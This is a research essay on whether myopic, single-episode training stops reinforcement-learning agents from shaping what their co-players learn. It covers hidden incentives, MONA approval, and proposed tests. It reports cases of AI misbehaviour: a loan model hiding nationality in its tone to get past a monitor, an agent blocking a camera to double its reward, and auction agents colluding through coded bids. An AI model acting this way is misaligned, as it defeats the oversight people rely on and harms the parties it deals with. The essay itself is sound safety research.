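One answer is that the line stays where it was, because myopia describes how far an objective reaches, and an agent that shapes its co-player during the episode still gets no credit for anything afterwards. Another is that the line should be given up, because people wanted myopic training partly to stop agents steering what others learn, and training on single episodes doesn't do that. A third is that the line remains, but a myopic agent's influence can outlast the episode. The co-player's own training can carry behaviour that the agent induced during a game into the co-player's weights, even though no objective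 rewards the agent for this.

### Two channels of influence

A co-player can store what it learns in its context or in its weights. Separately, the consequences for the agent can arrive before or after the agent's episode ends. In most of the examples so far, learning in context has had consequences within the same episode and learning in weights has had them in later episodes, but all four combinations exist.

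| Where the co-player stores what it learns | Consequences within the agent's episode | Consequences in later episodes |
|---|---|---|
| In its context | An in-context learner whose record starts empty in every game | A co-player that keeps its record, or notes on it, from one game to the next |
| In its weights | The naive learners that COALA-PG agents face, which update many times inside one meta-episode | A naive learner that updates after the agent's episode has ended |

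The within-episode channel is every way a move affects the agent's reward before its episode ends, and the between-episode channel is every way it affects reward later. Training on single episodes credits the agent only for effects through the within-episode channel, wherever the co-player stores them.

Farquhar and colleagues use a criterion from the study of causal diagrams to decide what training encourages an agent to control. In these diagrams, arrows run from each quantity to the quantities it influences. Training encourages the agent to control a quantity X if a path of arrows leads from the agent's move, through X, to a reward that the objective counts.

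In the frozen-learner experiment, the exploiter's move enters the learner's running summary of the game, the summary affects the learner's later moves, and those moves affect rewards up to round 100. Training therefore encourages the exploiter to control the summary. The learner's weights never change and its summary starts empty in every game, so the exploiter's moves cannot affect the learner in later games. This makes the experiment a clean case for comparing the first two answers.

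### Keeping the line, but measuring it in rounds

The frozen-learner experiment fits the view that myopic and shaping agents are still distinct. The A2C exploiter earned about 1.25 points a round entirely from consequences within 100 rounds, and its actions had no later consequences to reward.

The argument is weakest in its reliance on the word "episode". In *Two concepts of an "episode"*, a section of his 2023 report on scheming AIs, Carlsmith distinguishes the intuitive episode, which developers choose, from the incentivized episode, which the training process sets. If training runs from January to July, the incentivized episode can last at most six months, because no update can respond to anything after training ends, and it may be much shorter. An intuitive episode may be a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

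In COALA-PG's prisoner's dilemma, the intuitive episode is the ten-round game and the incentivized episode is the meta-episode of 200 rounds. A COALA-PG agent has no reason to care about round 201, just as the frozen learner's exploiter has no reason to care about round 101. ShapeLLM's objective also covered 100 rounds, in chains of five episodes. Yet researchers call its agent a shaper and treat the exploiter's training as ordinary reinforcement learning. The difference is that ShapeLLM's co-player learns in its weights, while the exploiter's learns in its context.

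The line therefore holds only if one compares the agent's horizon, in rounds, with the number of rounds a co-player needs to adapt. In the earlier 100-round example, repaying cooperation 60 per cent of the time overtook constant defection once the game was about 1.2 times as long as the co-player's trial period. An agent with a 100-round objective is short-sighted towards a co-player that needs 1,000 rounds to adapt, and far-sighted towards one that needs ten.

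Even a horizon stated in rounds describes only the objective, and a trained model's goals may extend beyond it. In Carlsmith's example, a model trained to collect as many gold coins as possible within ten minutes could end up with the goal of collecting gold coins over all time, as long as that goal earned enough reward during the ten minutes. Weis and colleagues expect their small networks to play 100 rounds roughly as they would an endless game, which implies that the networks' play hardly depends on where the objective ends. In a game of 1,000 rounds, an exploiter trained this way might keep giving up points for gains more than 100 rounds ahead, but Weis and colleagues describe results only for games of 100 rounds.

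A reader commenting on Carlsmith's text argues that the idea of an incentivized episode is confused, and that some of what he rules out by definition may only be rare. Carlsmith warns readers not to assume they know the incentivized episode of a training process before they have examined the details of that process.

### What people wanted from myopia

Whether the line between myopic and shaping agents is worth keeping depends on what it was meant to prevent. One concern was that a system would behave well only until its release. Shaping within the episode gives no new reason for that concern, because the exploiter gives up points only to recover them in the same game. Training on single games still doesn't reward a sacrifice whose benefits come only after release.

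The frozen-learner experiment contradicts the other hope, that a short-sighted agent would leave other agents' learning alone. Against the A2C exploiter, the learner ended up with at most 0.5 points a round, when mutual cooperation would have given it 1. Because it adapted, it lost at least 50 points over 100 rounds compared with mutual cooperation.

The influence doesn't outlast the game, because the learner's record is then gone and its weights haven't changed. This is only a limited defense of myopic training, since the learner starts the next game just as easy to exploit and loses the points again. A learner that updates its weights could learn from its losses. Some consequences also outlast the learner's memory of them, as when a negotiation ends in a signed contract.

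Shaping within the episode does erase the line in this respect, because a limit on the horizon restricts how late the agent's gains can arrive, and the agent can influence its co-player a great deal within that limit. This influence isn't always harmful. Agents in the mixed pool learned to cooperate because they could influence each other during a game, so stopping all such influence would also remove this route to cooperation.

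### How induced behaviour enters the weights

The frozen learner can't show a leak, since its weights never change. To see one, let the co-player in the 100-round example train too.

Suppose the co-player's weights are trained on its own return from games against the agent that reciprocates cooperation 60 per cent of the time. Each time the co-player cooperates, it gives up 1 point and gets back 1.2 on average, so each of the five defections in its trial period lowers its return by 0.2. Training eventually removes these defections, and the co-player cooperates from the first round. Its return rises by 1 point, to 18.8, and the agent's rises by 7, from 133.6 to 140.6, although the agent's policy has not changed and its own training objective never included the gain.

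The gain may not last. Testing whether the agent repays only loses this co-player points, so training can also gradually stop it from testing. Against a co-player that always cooperates, the agent's return is 200 − 99p, where p is the rate at which the agent repays. Training on single games would then push p to 0, and the co-player would lose a point in every round until its updates moved it back towards defection.

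Both agents have this structure in Weis and colleagues' experiment with two extortioners, since the PPI agents' weight updates carried cooperation that arose during games into later ones. Each agent was trained for its own reward, and nothing in the training rewarded it for changing the other's weights.

How behaviour learned in context gets into the weights depends on the algorithm. A2C makes a move more likely if it earned more than expected, so it carries over induced cooperation that earned the co-player more than it had predicted. PPI retrains on the record of past games, which Weis and colleagues describe as distilling the improved behaviour into the weights. Cooperation spreads from round 80 to round 1 because PPI favours moves with high simulated reward, and perhaps also because a small network applies what it learned from one history to others that resemble it. A network that copied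 its earlier play perfectly would cooperate after the same histories as before, so its opening would not change. Old games slow the process, since new ones make up only 9 per cent of the data after the first phase of the main experiment.

Leaks of this kind also occur without in-context learning. Meulemans and colleagues point out that any agent's actions change the histories from which its co-players learn. Two naive learners that defect teach each other to defect, and neither one's objective includes the resulting loss. With in-context learners, the agent's training has already optimised the pressure it applies during the game, and the co-player's training then preserves some of the effect.

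### From side effect to incentive

A leak is a side effect, but a change elsewhere in the training process can turn it into something that training rewards. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve performance. They call it revealed if the learner would learn the behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and hidden if it would not. In the example above, the incentive to move the co-player's weights is present, because moving them is worth 7 points in every later game, but training on single games hides it. Krueger and colleagues note that hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, which can still happen incidentally.

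They study the broader problem of auto-induced distributional shift, in which an algorithm's own behaviour changes the data it later receives. A co-player whose weights respond to the agent's play is one example. Their prisoner's dilemma against one's past self is a simple version of the problem. Cooperating costs the agent half a point now and adds 1 point to its next reward, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −½. Past cooperation raises the current reward by the same amount whichever move the agent now makes, so the step-myopic policy gradient still learns to defect.

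Krueger and colleagues added population-based training as an outer loop, which compares whole agents at regular intervals. An agent that has been cooperating benefits from its earlier moves, so it tends to survive when weak performers are replaced. Failures were more common with larger populations and shorter intervals. They occurred even when selection took place after every step, because an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated one step ago. When Krueger and colleagues instead used a second policy gradient as the outer loop, agents cooperated only if the interval was longer than one step.

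Q-learning failed without any outer loop, settling at 80 to 90 per cent cooperation in three of five runs. It keeps a running estimate of the reward for each move. While the agent is mostly cooperating, an occasional defection earns ½, which raises the estimate for defection. Once the agent switches to defection, it earns −½ each time, the estimate drops, and it goes back to cooperating. The algorithm ignores future reward, but its estimate for each move reflects the conditions under which the agent usually makes that move.

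The equivalent in a two-player game would be to select agents by their reward in later games, while their co-players keep the weights they learned in earlier ones. Carlsmith describes a version with the strategy game StarCraft. If 1,000 agents play 100 games each and the designers keep the one that does best in the last game, selection favours any agent that can sacrifice earlier games to do better in the last. Against learning co-players, an agent would do this by using the earlier games to teach them.

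Large batches do not prevent an outer loop from selecting for shaping. A single move affects a co-player's update less as the batch grows, but the outer loop compares whole policies. A policy plays the same way in every game of the batch, so its effect on the update does not shrink as a single move's does.

Krueger and colleagues' remedy was to rotate the learners, which in a two-player setting would mean giving each agent a new co-player after every game. In the prisoner's dilemma test, rotation brought cooperation close to the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation could still reach 20 per cent with ten learners and selection after every step.

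Rotation did not work in their simulation of a news recommender. Showing simulated users an article increases their interest in similar articles, and users whose interests match what they see come back more often. Recommenders trained in the ordinary way therefore changed their users as a side effect. With population-based training, users' interests and the mix of users both changed faster, and interests also changed more overall. This extra change is the effect of the newly revealed incentive. It appeared only among recommenders with an accuracy above 60 per cent, so weak learners can make a training process look safer than it is.

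Carlsmith expects outer loops to exert weaker pressure than gradient updates in many cases, and he sets aside the selection that occurs when researchers try several algorithms and keep the best. Weis and colleagues' tuning of A2C is a loop of this kind, but it probably has little effect because it selects learning rates and similar settings rather than weights.

### What restrictions do to both players

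Designers could close either channel, and the 100-round example gives a rough estimate of the points lost under each method. The table shows points per 100 rounds, with the extortioner's repayment rate at 0.6. The co-player's weights are frozen in every row except the first.

| Restriction | What the agent learns | Agent | Co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the co-player trains too | Repay 60 per cent of the time | 140.6 | 18.8 |
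| Freeze the co-player's weights | Repay 60 per cent of the time | 133.6 | 17.8 |
| End the episode, or clear the co-player's record, every ten rounds | Always defect | 100 | −50 |
| Count only the immediate reward | Always defect | 10 | −5 |
| Count the immediate reward plus approval for repaying cooperation | Always repay | 96 | 93 |

Two of these restrictions stop the shaping but leave the co-player worse off than extortion did, because the agent shaped the co-player through repayments that were also the co-player's only income. Preventing an agent from influencing its co-player therefore does not necessarily protect the co-player.

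### Approving each step

In step-myopic training, the objective counts no reward that a move could affect through the co-player's record. Farquhar and colleagues prove a more general result for MONA, their method that optimises each step separately and adds an overseer's approval to the immediate reward. They show that, at each step, training encourages the agent to control only the current state, the immediate reward and the approval.

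The approval determines what long-term behaviour the agent learns. If an overseer adds 1.5 points whenever the agent reciprocates a cooperative move, reciprocating gains the agent a net half point, so it always does so. An overseer who doesn't expect the co-player to adapt would see no benefit in reciprocating, and the agent would always defect. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the later return under optimal play, the step-myopic agent learns a policy that is optimal for the ordinary return. In the example, that policy would exploit the co-player as far as possible. MONA therefore prevents extortion only if the overseer does not approve it.

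In a second experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, a language model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it after seeing only the rewritten text. In the artificial data, nationality always predicts the correct decision, and cash flow predicts it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality in the rewrite. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, and the monitor rarely penalised it. Changing only the nationality on the forms sharply lowered its score. In one pair of applications that differed only in nationality, the model described the finances more critically for the English applicant than for the Welsh one. The MONA model scored about as high as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its score.

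Farquhar and colleagues then generated the approval for each rewrite by having a frozen model complete the episode and using its result. The agent again learned to encode nationality in the tone of its text, and the frozen model's decisions followed it. This shows that when approval depends on how another model actually reacts, an agent can learn to influence that model through context. The case is not extortion, because the frozen model has no payoffs of its own and doesn't move towards a best response. But an overseer who rated moves in a game by simulating the rest of it against a copy of the co-player would bring back the incentive to shape.

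Approval based on the overseer's own judgement can keep an agent from learning good moves that the overseer mistakes for bad ones. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have produced "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a mistake. A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer, because judging a move is easier than finding it. Farquhar and colleagues also prove that the trained agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval reflects how that expert would fare after each move.

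The one test with two agents was inconclusive. Farquhar and colleagues had pairs of agents compete in a series of auctions, with each agent guaranteed to value the item more in half of them. The researchers expected agents trained on one auction at a time to bid up to their limits, and agents trained on the whole series to take turns winning at very low prices. Agents trained on the whole series tried this. Some hinted at their limits in messages, and some encoded them in the opening bid, with 0.0001 for a high limit and 0.01 for a low one. But they always returned to bidding up to their limits, like the agents trained on single auctions. Farquhar and colleagues suspect problems with the training set-up, so the test doesn't show whether the shorter horizon prevents agents from coordinating.

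The auction also shows why a shorter horizon has mixed effects. Bidders who take turns over a long series are cooperating with each other but colluding against the seller, so a horizon too short for them to learn to collude is also too short for them to learn to cooperate.

### Ending the episode before the co-player adapts

A shorter episode works like a partial version of step-myopic training that keeps the reward arriving within a few steps. Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon in a small grid world where an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole for 1 point. A camera ended the episode when it saw the box go in, but the agent could block the camera with a box and score twice. With a horizon of one step and good approval, the agent did the task as intended, while with a long enough horizon it learned to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent needed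 a longer horizon to do the task, but even with a lot of noise, there were horizons at which it did the task well without cheating.

A designer can set a similar window for shaping only if they know how fast the co-player adapts. A ten-round limit prevents an agent from shaping a co-player that takes ten rounds to settle, but if the co-player settles after two, the agent has eight rounds left to collect its gains. PPI agents simulated only 15 rounds ahead and still learned to exploit the frozen learner. As models adapt faster in context, episodes would have to get shorter.

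A lower discount factor, the usual alternative, has no sharp boundary. At a factor of 0.8, a reward ten rounds away still keeps about 11 per cent of its weight. Farquhar and colleagues describe a fixed cut-off that gives full weight to nearby rewards and none to those beyond it. They caution that the agent still isn't entirely indifferent to rewards beyond the cut-off, because those rewards shape its later moves, which affect the rewards within the cut-off. They also give an example in which a longer horizon lowers the total, because a one-step agent happens to take a path worth 91 and a two-step agent takes one worth −91. Shortening the horizon usually reduces what an agent can achieve through long plans, but this isn't guaranteed in every environment.

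But the agent also loses the rewards that would have taught it to cooperate. In the ten-round version of the example, training produces a constant defector, which in longer games would be a worse partner than the extortioner.

### Clearing the record or freezing the weights

Weis and colleagues clear the co-player's record between episodes, so influence can't carry over through the co-player's context. Anything else the co-player can write and later read, such as a notes file, would also have to be cleared.

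Clearing the record during a game also closes the within-episode channel, but the co-player then loses what it has learned about its partner. In the example, a co-player whose record is cleared every ten rounds restarts its trial each time. It cooperates in half the rounds for the whole game and never learns that the agent always defects, so it ends with −50 points. Without any record, it couldn't even play tit-for-tat. The designer has to give up the co-player's ability to recognise and respond to its partner, which is often the reason for using a model that learns in context.

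Freezing the co-player's weights, by contrast, stops the leak by preventing the agent from influencing those weights between episodes. It does not prevent influence through context, as the frozen-learner experiment shows. In the table, freezing does not reduce the co-player's losses. It lowers the agent's score by 7 points per game, but those points were never part of the agent's objective.

A frozen co-player also cannot become harder to exploit through further training, as DUOS did in matching pennies. It would need some other defence, such as refusing unequal splits, before its weights stopped changing.

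### Measurements that would tell the cases apart

Suppose an agent gives up points early in a game and its co-player cooperates later. To help find out why, an experimenter could clear the co-player's record, freeze its weights or shorten the episode, and check each time whether the shaping persists. The table gives the expected results if the influence works only through context, if it also changes the weights as a side effect, or if some part of the training process rewards changing the weights.

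| Change | Context only | Context, with a leak into the weights | Reward for moving the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear the co-player's record halfway through a game, with all weights fixed | Cooperation drops to its original opening level, then recovers | Cooperation stays above that level | Cooperation stays above that level |
| Freeze the co-player's weights and retrain the agent | The agent still gives up early points | The agent still gives up early points, but the co-player's opening no longer changes | The agent stops giving up points that the same game doesn't return |
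| Retrain the agent in episodes shorter than the co-player's adaptation time | The agent stops giving up early points | The agent stops giving up early points | The agent continues to give up early points |

In the example, a co-player with no trace of the agent in its weights would cooperate in five of the ten rounds after the reset, and one whose weights had absorbed the cooperation would cooperate in all ten. But a co-player may have opened cooperatively before it ever met the agent, so the record test needs a baseline of how often it cooperates in the opening rounds, measured before the two train together. The experimenter could also have the co-player play a constant defector before and after that training. If it takes longer to stop cooperating afterward, training has replaced some of its adaptation with habit.

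The frozen-learner experiment is already a freezing test, and the exploiter kept shaping. The two-extortioner experiment still needs one because Weis and colleagues updated both agents at once, so their result combines the pressure within games with the changes across games. An experimenter could freeze one agent while training the other, then swap them. If cooperation rose during each game against the frozen agent, that rise would come from the frozen agent's adaptation in context. Any further rise when both agents train would include the leak, along with changes in how hard each agent pressures the other.

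For the short-episode test, the co-player should learn only through weight updates, like the one in the earlier two-episode table. Against that co-player, defecting earns more reward in the first episode, but repaying earns more over both. An agent trained on one episode at a time should learn to defect. If it learns to repay, something has revealed the between-episode incentive. This would be a two-player version of Krueger and colleagues' test, and the experimenter could run it first with the policy gradient alone, then with population-based training, and then with the tuning procedure used in the real experiment.

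Testing the effect of a shorter episode requires training a new agent at that length. An agent trained on 100 rounds might still reciprocate in a ten-round game out of habit, which would not show what the shorter objective rewards. Having the trained agent play a much longer game against a slower learner would show whether its behaviour extends beyond its training horizon.

A few runs are not enough for these tests. Q-learning failed Krueger and colleagues' test in three of five runs and passed in the other two. If a training method reveals a hidden incentive in one run out of five on average, there is a 33 per cent chance that none of five runs will reveal it. It takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent.
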